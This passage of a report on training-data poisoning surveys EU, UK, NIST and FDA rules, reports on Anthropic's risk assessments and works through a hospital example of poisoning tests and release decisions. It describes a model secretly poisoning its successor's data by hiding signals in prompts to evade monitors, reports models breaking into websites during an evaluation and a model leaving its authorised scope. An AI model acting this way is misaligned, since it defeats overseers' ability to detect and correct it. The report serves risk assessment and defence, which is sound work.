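None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

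The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to support Article 15. Once the European Commission publishes the reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The standard will therefore probably do more than the Act to determine whether "appropriate" measures include a simulated attack.

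### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, including large language models. Providers must evaluate these models, including with adversarial testing, and must also reduce "systemic risks" and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It sets no equivalent threshold for poisoned training data.

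Developers can use the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) to show that they comply. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories agree to reduce the risk of sabotage during training, and the code lists checking training data for signs of tampering as one way to do this. They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk and agree to go ahead with a model only if it meets them.

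The code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. A backdoor would affect the release decision mainly if it made one of these risks more likely. Sun and colleagues' backdoor, which inserted a chosen year or animal into poems, presumably would not affect the decision.

### Voluntary standards

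The British government published a *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, built its own baseline, TS 104 223, on that code. Both are voluntary, although their main provisions use the word "shall".

Under the British code, developers have to consider data poisoning when they analyse threats. If they train on public data, they also have to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they used it. The code requires these records because people are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If a developer learned that an expired domain had been serving altered images, the records would help identify which models had trained on them, though they wouldn't prevent the attack.

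The code also includes security testing for every model before release, but doesn't specify a poisoning attack or a pass mark.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes the attacks in much more detail, but it is also voluntary. It does not recommend an acceptable level of risk because this depends so much on the application. A developer could therefore use the taxonomy to decide which attacks to simulate, but not what attack success rate is too high.

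### Medical devices in the United States

Most moderate-risk and high-risk medical devices can't go on sale in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved them. If a device can connect to the internet, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also requires the manufacturer to have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, a plan for dealing with new vulnerabilities and a list of the software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks these.

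Section 524B doesn't mention poisoning. In January 2025, the FDA named it as a threat to AI devices in draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. Such guidance isn't binding, and the draft doesn't set a number of poisoned samples or a maximum attack success rate (ASR).

Suppose a manufacturer trains a tumour classifier on hospital scans. FDA reviewers could ask how the manufacturer knows that nobody altered the labels. The manufacturer might answer with access logs and a second reading of the scans by independent doctors, without running a resilience test. But it would have to satisfy an outside authority before selling the device, unlike the provider of a credit-scoring system in the EU.

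The next table compares the duties. None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for poisoning.

| Text | Is it binding? | Precautions | Testing before release | Withholding a system that fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Measures against poisoning "where appropriate" | Required, but with no specified poisoning test | Required if the system doesn't comply, though the provider is often the judge |
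| AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models | The Act is binding, the code is voluntary | Checks for tampering, as an example | Adversarial testing, with no specified poisoning test | Signatories agree to stop if they find the risk unacceptable |
| British code and ETSI baseline | No | Threat analysis and records of public data | Security testing, with no specified poisoning test | No specific duty |
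| NIST taxonomy | No | Describes possible defences | No duty | No duty |
| FDA review | The law is binding, the AI guidance is not | General cybersecurity, with poisoning named in draft guidance | Evidence of safety and security, with no specified poisoning test | The FDA can refuse permission to sell |

### How Anthropic assesses poisoning by its own models

These texts leave the choice of evidence largely to developers, so a lot depends on what developers do voluntarily. Anthropic publishes regular reports on how its models might contribute to a catastrophe. Since a pilot report by Anthropic (2025), these reports have listed "Poisoning the Training Data of Future Models" as one of the paths to harm.

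The suspected attacker in this case is one of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic uses its models to write and edit training data, so a model with harmful goals could add examples that give its successor the same goals. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the model would have to add enough poisoned examples to change its successor while keeping each one subtle and the total amount of suspicious data small.

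Anthropic rates how strongly several factors reduce this risk. The table compares Anthropic's February 2026 ratings for Claude Opus 4.6 with its April ratings for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model.

| Factor that reduces the risk | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is unlikely to try | Strong | Moderate |
| Review of the training data (plus monitoring, in April) | Moderate | Weak |
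| Better safeguards in future | Weak | Weak |

Anthropic tested its models in simulated scenarios, studied their internal workings and monitored how people used them. It found "essentially no signs" that either model had the goal of making its successor both harmful and deceptive.

Anthropic also argues that a single lapse wouldn't be enough. In February, it wrote that the attack would take "much more" data than a model could produce in one transcript, meaning one continuous session of work. In April, it dropped the word "much", and neither document gives a number. Sun and colleagues planted simple behaviours with ten poisoned examples, which a model could easily write in one session, but giving a successor a lasting harmful goal would probably take far more.

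Anthropic runs automatic filters over much, but not all, of its training data, and staff regularly check samples by hand. It expects to catch most attempts to add egregiously harmful examples to fine-tuning data, or large amounts of suspicious data at any stage, but says these checks aren't enough to rule out the risk. Anthropic leaves some details of the filters out of the public versions to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders can't judge how well the filters work.

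The April document gives two reasons why data review may not help much. Anthropic is usually less strict when it reviews the data used to train its automated monitors, and a model could tamper with a small part of a dataset after the filters have run. Automated monitoring of the model's work would then have to catch the tampering.

Anthropic also describes an attack that would need no obviously suspicious code:

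1. While writing prompts for generating training data, the model hides a signal in some of them.
2. Later, another copy of the model receives those prompts and recognises the signal.
3. That copy writes poisoned answers, which go into the training data.

Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview might not manage this without reasoning about the plan in text that the monitors can read.

There is some reason to doubt how quickly Anthropic would notice. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. In three cases, they broke into real websites. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review that followed events at OpenAI. This shows that serious misbehaviour by its models can go unnoticed for some time, though it doesn't measure how well its monitors would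 spot poisoned data.

In February, Anthropic argued that large amounts of poison too subtle to detect would have difficulty overcoming the effect of ordinary training on clean data. This seems to conflict with experiments by Souly and colleagues, some of them from Anthropic, in which extra clean data gave little protection.

The kind of poison may explain the difference. Clean data normally contains no examples of a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to correct how the model responds to that trigger. A general change in a model's goals would also affect its behaviour in ordinary situations, where clean examples would counteract the change. Anthropic's argument is therefore more convincing for a general change than for a backdoor.

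The April document treats backdoors as a separate problem. Anthropic says the poisoned data would be "much easier" to create for behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. It would be harder to write the code for the dataset without alerting a monitor and to choose a trigger. The trigger must not come up in Anthropic's audits, but it has to occur naturally after release or serve as a signal between models. The company name in Hu and colleagues' experiment might be such a trigger.

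### Evidence from deliberate training

None of the evidence Anthropic lists for this path comes from poisoning a copy of the production training data, retraining and measuring the result. Anthropic worked on the experiments with 250 poisoned documents, but it presented them as research on simple backdoors with "low-stakes" behaviours, not as a test of a model awaiting release.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 discusses related experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave. In one, the company needed "heavy-handed" training to give a model a hidden objective, and then intensive adversarial training to stop the model from readily revealing it. Anthropic concludes that small changes to its normal training are unlikely to produce a model with consistent or subtle harmful goals.

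Those experiments mostly used models between Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are less capable than Opus 4.6. They also provide little evidence about narrow backdoors. In a passage quoted by NDTV, Anthropic says it expects narrow bad behaviour, including backdoors from intentional poisoning, "to be especially difficult to catch".

Poisoning also weakens Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 is probably safe partly because it resembles Opus 4.5, which many people used without seeing signs of dangerous goals. The company acknowledges that data poisoning could substantially change a model's goals even if the training methods and capabilities stayed the same, and that it can't definitively rule this out. Experience with an earlier model is useful evidence about accidental flaws from a shared training method, but much weaker evidence against poison that someone added to the new model's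 data.

### Poisoning by people

The Opus 4.6 sabotage report excludes threats in which intentional harm by people plays a central role. Its "very low" risk rating therefore doesn't cover a propagandist who floods the web with false articles or an employee who changes a dataset for a competitor.

Anthropic's August report also covered "engineered" misalignment, which a person or an AI model causes on purpose, including through data poisoning, and rated the risk as low. The company argued that planting a capable backdoor that evades detection would be difficult, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe.

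Mowshowitz also guesses that the risk is low, but finds the arguments weak. He doubts that planting a backdoor is as hard as Anthropic claims, though he declines to explain why in public. He adds that somebody could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much more harm than they intended. For example, a criminal might plant a backdoor in a coding agent to steal money, without knowing that a hospital or power company would use the same agent. Few people want a catastrophe, but more might take such a risk for profit.

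In the same report, Anthropic raised its overall rating for harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change therefore doesn't reflect new evidence about poisoning. Anthropic repeated the new rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Mowshowitz notes that no strict definition seems to separate "very low", "low" and "medium", so nobody could use these ratings as a numerical pass mark.

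Before its models can greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic intends to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI systems examine them. Among other things, these systems would look for training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution, the company's published description of how its models should behave. This could help investigators trace poisoned data to its source and catch some of it before training.

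### Decisions not to release a model

Developers have held back finished models for other reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It instead gave a limited group of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work.

Axios reported in August that Anthropic also had no plan to release an internal model called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Mowshowitz guessed that it might be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release.

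In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The stated reasons for holding back Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra don't include a resilience test or a backdoor audit. OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaving, but a model with a backdoor might not misbehave visibly enough for such tests to catch it.

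## Turning test results into a decision to deploy

No law or standard sets a pass mark for poisoning, so each developer must decide what a test result means for a release. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave this question out of their taxonomy. They argue that adversarial testing before release can prevent many attacks and make others too much trouble for some attackers, but that organisations may need further measures when the stakes are high.

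Other industries approach similar decisions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and say that the people affected have to decide how much of it to tolerate. Applied to poisoning, this suggests six steps:

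1. List the data sources an attacker could reach.
2. Set a poison budget for each source, based on that access.
3. Write down the pass criteria before running any test.
4. Run label-flipping, backdoor and gradient-based attacks on copies of the data, plus an adaptive attack designed to get past the defences.
5. Audit the model that will ship and the data it trained on.
6. Decide.

The hospital in this example and all the numbers are invented. The hospital wants a classifier to sort emergency patients into "urgent" and "can wait", using their vital signs and written notes. It retrains the model from scratch every month on the last 24 months of records, 72,000 of its own and 24,000 from four partner clinics.

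Hospitals have started to plan for this threat. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) cites November 2025 guidance in which a coalition of more than 400 healthcare organisations named model poisoning as a threat to AI medical devices.

### From access to budgets

*Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021) ranks an attacker's access to data from weak to strong: reading it, injecting new examples, modifying existing ones, and corrupting the data's logic. It counts retraining as a separate point of attack. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) maps attacks on a healthcare system and lists three conditions that enable poisoning: access to the training data or pipeline, scheduled retraining, and missing filters. The invented hospital meets the first two conditions.

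In healthcare, changing existing training data may be difficult or impossible, while adding new records may be fairly easy, according to *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020). The hospital therefore gives the clinics' uploads a larger poisoning budget than its own records.

| Source | Who could poison it | Access | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital's own records | A staff member with editing rights | Change labels | 100 labels |
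| Partner clinics | Anyone who takes over one clinic's upload account | Add false records with any label | 750 records |
| Public language model that processes the notes | Its supplier, or someone who poisoned its training data | Unknown | None that the hospital can calculate |

The budget of 100 labels comes from the records system, which alerts a supervisor when an account changes more than that. Each clinic uploads 250 records a month, and the hospital checks the uploads against the clinics' own files once a quarter. An attacker could therefore get three uploads through before a check, for a total of 750 records, or 0.8% of the training data.

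Poisoning the hospital's own data can't show whether the public language model already contains a backdoor, so the audit will have to check for one.

### Pass criteria

The clean model misses 5% of urgent patients under the age of one, the group on which it does worst. Before testing, the hospital sets four rules:

- **Worst-affected group:** no retrained model may miss more than 8% of the urgent patients in any group.
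- **Attack success rate (ASR):** when the tester adds a trigger to the notes of urgent patients, the model may mark at most 10% of them "can wait".
- **Retrainings:** the tester retrains the model 59 times for each attack. A retraining that breaks either limit counts as a success for the attacker, and one success fails the process.
- **Responsibility:** the medical director, who didn't build the model, decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

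The 8% and 10% limits are judgements about how many missed patients the hospital could tolerate, which no experiment can determine. The hospital includes 400 urgent infants in the test set because, with only 50, one missed child would change the measured miss rate by two percentage points.

The first rule covers every group because small groups are easy to attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a whole subpopulation that need little knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned examples proportional to the size of the group. Urgent infants are one such small group, with only 600 in the hospital's own records over two years.

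### Why the number of retrainings matters

Geiping and colleagues point out that the same poisoned dataset may work in one retraining and fail in the next, because training is partly random. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) found that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack one subpopulation varied widely with the model's starting values. Some models happened to make more errors on that group before the attack, so the attacker needed fewer poisoned examples.

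Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial of a new drug finds no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact upper limit on the true rate when none of n independent patients has the side effect:

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For poisoning, n is the number of independent retrainings and the "side effect" is a successful attack. With 20 retrainings and no success, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. If the attack really worked 13.9% of the time, 20 failures in a row would still happen in 5% of such tests.

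| Retrainings, none successful | 95% upper bound on the attack's chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63.2% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

An attack must fail in all of 59 retrainings to bring the upper bound on its success rate below 5%, since 58 leave a bound of 5.03%. The hospital's model retrains in ten minutes, so 59 retrainings for each of four attacks take about 39 hours. Developers of large language models can rarely retrain that many times. If they retrained only three times and the attack failed every time, the bound would still be 63.2%.

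The tester has to choose the number of retrainings in advance, because adding more after a success makes the test easier to pass. A plan for 93 retrainings would have allowed one success and still kept the bound below 5%. But if the tester plans 59 and runs another 34 only when one of the 59 succeeds, still allowing one success in total, an attack with a true success rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time.

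The retrainings also have to be independent, with new poisoned examples, a new target and a new seed each time. According to *MetaPoison* (2020), the success of an attack on one image depends more on the particular image than on the two classes involved. Fifty-nine retrainings against a single target that is hard to attack would therefore be weak evidence about other targets. Even with random targets, the bound applies to the average success rate of that kind of attack, and an attacker who can practise on a similar model may choose an easier target.

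### Why more test inputs don't help

Suppose the hospital retrains the model once on poisoned data, tests it on 10,000 patients with the trigger in their notes, and finds no effect. This doesn't establish that the attack works less than 0.03% of the time, because retraining the model again on the same data could give a different result.

An attack might plant a backdoor in only one retraining out of ten, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 95% when it works and no effect otherwise. A tester who retrains once then has a 90% chance of getting a model without the backdoor, and testing that model on a million patients instead of 10,000 would give the same result. Testing on 10,000 patients measures one model very precisely, but it can't show how often retraining would produce a model with the backdoor.

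If the tester instead retrains 20 times and tests each model on 500 patients, the number of test inputs is the same, but the chance of seeing the backdoor at least once rises from 10% to

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

With 59 retrainings, it is 99.8%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a side effect, as well as how many patients they studied. A weak attack is like a poor search for side effects. If the tester's code mistakenly removes the trigger from the training data, the attack will fail in all 59 retrainings, and the formula will still give a bound below 5%.

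### The hospital's results

The hospital has a filter that removes uploaded records if an unusual phrase appears mostly with one label. All four attacks have to get past it.

| Attack | Route and budget | Worst result in 59 retrainings | Retrainings over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label flips on urgent infants | Staff account, 100 labels | 7.25% of urgent infants missed | 0 |
| Backdoor with one fixed phrase | Clinic account, 750 records | ASR of 7% | 0 |
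| Gradient-based poison aimed at infants | Clinic account, 750 records | 9.5% of urgent infants missed | 3 |
| Adaptive backdoor designed to pass the filter | Clinic account, 750 records | ASR of 94% | 52 |

The filter removes most of the poisoned records that use the fixed phrase. The adaptive attack varies the wording and includes the phrase in some correctly labelled records, so the filter keeps nearly all of the poisoned records. A hospital that had tested only the fixed-phrase backdoor would have thought its filter worked.

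Across all 59 retrainings, the gradient-based attack causes the model to miss an average of 6.2% of urgent infants, which is within the limit. However, patients depend on whichever model is in use that month, and about one retraining in 20 is too dangerous. If the poison stayed in the data for a year and each monthly retraining had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad month would be

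1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%

The process therefore fails two of the four tests.

### From attack success to the chance of harm

An ASR of 94% doesn't mean that the hospital has a 94% chance of harming someone. For a backdoor to cause harm, several things have to happen:

chance that someone uses a working backdoor = P(poison enters the data) × P(it passes the filters) × P(retraining plants the backdoor) × P(someone activates it)

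Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The attack success rate (ASR) measures what happens after all four steps, so it doesn't provide any of these probabilities. The retrainings help estimate the third, and the adaptive test gives some idea of the second.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that an attacker gets 750 false records into the uploads in a given year. If the filter misses them half the time, retraining plants the backdoor in 52 of 59 cases, and someone activates it half the time, the chance of an activated backdoor is about 0.4% a year. If the chance of entry is 20%, that figure rises to about 4%, even though every test result is the same. Public evidence about real attackers is so thin that the hospital can't know which figure is closer. It can still use the formula to compare routes and see what each precaution would change.

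*SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI* (2024) notes that an attacker's ability to activate a backdoor depends on whether they also control inputs to the deployed model. An attacker who has taken over a clinic's systems may have this control, because the clinic writes referral notes that the hospital's model processes. Someone who can only add training records might never be able to use the trigger.

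Flipped labels and the gradient-based attack need no trigger, so they affect ordinary patients as soon as the hospital starts using the model. About 25 urgent infants arrive each month, and in the worst retraining, the gradient-based attack would cause the model to miss roughly one more of them. That could be worse than a backdoor with an ASR of 94% that nobody ever activates.

### Examining the model that will ship

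The failed tests show that the hospital's process is vulnerable to poisoning, not that the model it wants to release is poisoned. To find out whether it is, the hospital needs separate evidence about its real data and model.

It asks clinic staff to look up a random 20% of the 24,000 clinic records in their own files. If the data contained 25 false records, the chance that none of them would be in the sample is

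0.8^25 ≈ 0.4%

At five minutes a record, the 4,800 checks take 400 hours, or about ten weeks for one person. The hospital finds 37 discrepancies, all typing errors. It also reads the log of label changes and finds a matching medical reason for each.

An auditor then searches the model for phrases that act as triggers. When "slept well" is added to the notes, the model misses 9% of infants who need urgent care, up from 5%. The phrase is common in genuine records of mild illness from every clinic, so the model could have learned to link the two without anyone planting it. The hospital records the finding in a hazard log, a list of known dangers and what has been done about them, and warns the triage nurses.

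The audit finds nothing suspicious in the public language model, but this is weaker evidence than the record checks. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) identifies conditions in which two families of detection method can't find a backdoor, and warns against relying too much on detection after training. If the audit had raised an alarm, the hospital would have needed to investigate before drawing a conclusion, since most alarms may be false when few models are poisoned.

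### Four possible decisions

| What the evidence shows | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| The process passes at budgets that match real access, and checks of the model and its data find no poison | Release |
| The process fails at the original budget but passes at a smaller one that new controls can enforce, and checks find no poison | Release with conditions |
| Some data is suspect or impossible to check, but the remaining data can train a good enough model | Retrain from trusted data |
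| No trusted data is good enough, or the remaining risk is too high for the risk owner to accept | Refuse |

The hospital can't simply release the model, because an attacker with one clinic's account could poison next month's version. It decides to hold each upload for 30 days while clinic staff look up 50 of its 250 records in their own files. An attacker who adds 25 false records, whether in one upload or over two years, has about a 0.4% chance of avoiding every check, by the same calculation used for the existing records.

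The hospital therefore lowers the clinic budget from 750 records to 25 and reruns the two attacks that succeeded. Neither succeeds in 59 retrainings. With 50 records, the adaptive backdoor succeeds four times, so the safety margin is small. The medical director approves release with conditions.

This decision holds only while the clinics keep checking records. If they stop, the budget goes back to 750, a level at which the process has already failed the test, and the hospital has to stop adding clinic data. The checks would fail against an attacker who could change the clinics' own files.

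If one clinic had been unable to confirm its records, the hospital could have removed that clinic's 6,000 records and trained the model on the rest. It would then have had to repeat the accuracy tests, because removing the data might make the model worse for some patients. If the public language model had contained a backdoor and no substitute had been available, the hospital should have refused to release the system.

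### What the conditions do

The hospital stores the source and upload date of every record. If it discovers an attack after release, it can trace the model's misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it, a process Vassilev and colleagues call poison forensics. The hospital also compares the mix of labels in each upload with that of previous months. *AI Product Security* (2023) recommends such checks because they make the attacker do more work, but warns that they are not a complete defence.

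Delaying ingestion by 30 days gives the clinics time to check records before the model learns from them, but the model also takes a month longer to learn about a new disease.

The hospital keeps its old models so that it can roll back quickly, but last month's version may not be old enough. If false records entered training in March and the hospital finds them in June, the March, April and May models were all trained on them, and it has to go back to February's. The false records' upload dates show which version is safe.

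Hu and colleagues argue that monitoring a deployed agent's behaviour is the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee clean training data. For the hospital, this means checking whether patients marked "can wait" later needed urgent care.

Monitoring detects problems slowly in small groups, so it can't replace the tests before release. A clean model misses about 1.25 urgent infants a month, and a model with twice the error rate misses 2.5. If the hospital investigates whenever the model misses five or more in a month, it will have a false alarm in about 1% of months, but only an 11% chance each month of noticing a doubled error rate.

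Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining monitoring with data audits, model audits and secure infrastructure. For the hospital, better security on the clinics' upload accounts would make it harder for poisoned data to enter.

### Each retraining reopens the question

The hospital's evidence about its first model doesn't cover the second, which trains on different data. In the incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list, attackers made their poison after the first release, counting on the developer to update the model. They also describe a risk to industrial systems that detect cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings, so an attacker who imitates faulty sensors while those readings are being collected could teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

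The hospital needs to repeat all the simulated attacks when it adds a data source, changes the filter or model design, or learns of a better attack, but not every month. Each month, before replacing the current model, it checks the new records, audits the new model and compares the two models' error rates for each group.

Self-driving vehicle engineers have a similar practice. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes "dynamic" safety cases, which developers update with evidence from real use. The safety standard UL 4600 requires developers to track measurements that could show a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For the hospital, one such measurement is the share of clinic records that staff confirm each month.

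### Do pass marks help?

One objection to numerical thresholds is that developers will tune their systems to pass. The hospital could adjust its filter until the adaptive backdoor failed, run the same attack again and report a success. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often look very powerful but quickly fail against attacks their designers hadn't foreseen. They recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it.

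Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into hard standards for a related reason. They argue that fixed rules leave less room for arguments specific to each system. They compare AI with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because they didn't crash in tests.

Once the developers have used an attack to improve the filter, it no longer counts as an independent test. The hospital can reduce this problem by having a separate team design a new attack after the filter is finished. It also has to avoid lowering the number of records the attacker is assumed to be able to poison just to pass the test, which is much easier than improving the defence. Lowering that number from 750 to 25 would look suspicious if the hospital hadn't introduced a check that outsiders can examine and a calculation they can repeat.

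The argument for thresholds is that without them, people can explain away almost any result. When only three of 59 retrainings exceed the limit and the average is acceptable, a team that has worked on a model for a year will be tempted to release it. Feakins and colleagues warn about "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving a decision somebody has already made.

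The case for thresholds is stronger as long as the hospital treats passing as necessary but not sufficient for release. Tuning can make a pass misleading, so the hospital should ask for more evidence after a pass, but a failure is still just as serious. A failure should stop the release until the hospital changes the process or the risk owner explains in writing why the system should go ahead.

There can be good reasons to deploy a model despite some risk of poisoning. British safety regulation uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows a risk owner to accept some risk when the cost of reducing it further would grossly exceed the benefit. If nurses working without the model missed 15% of urgent infants, refusing to release a model that misses 5% could also harm patients. The medical director would have to weigh that harm against the risk of poisoning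 and record the reasons before releasing the model.
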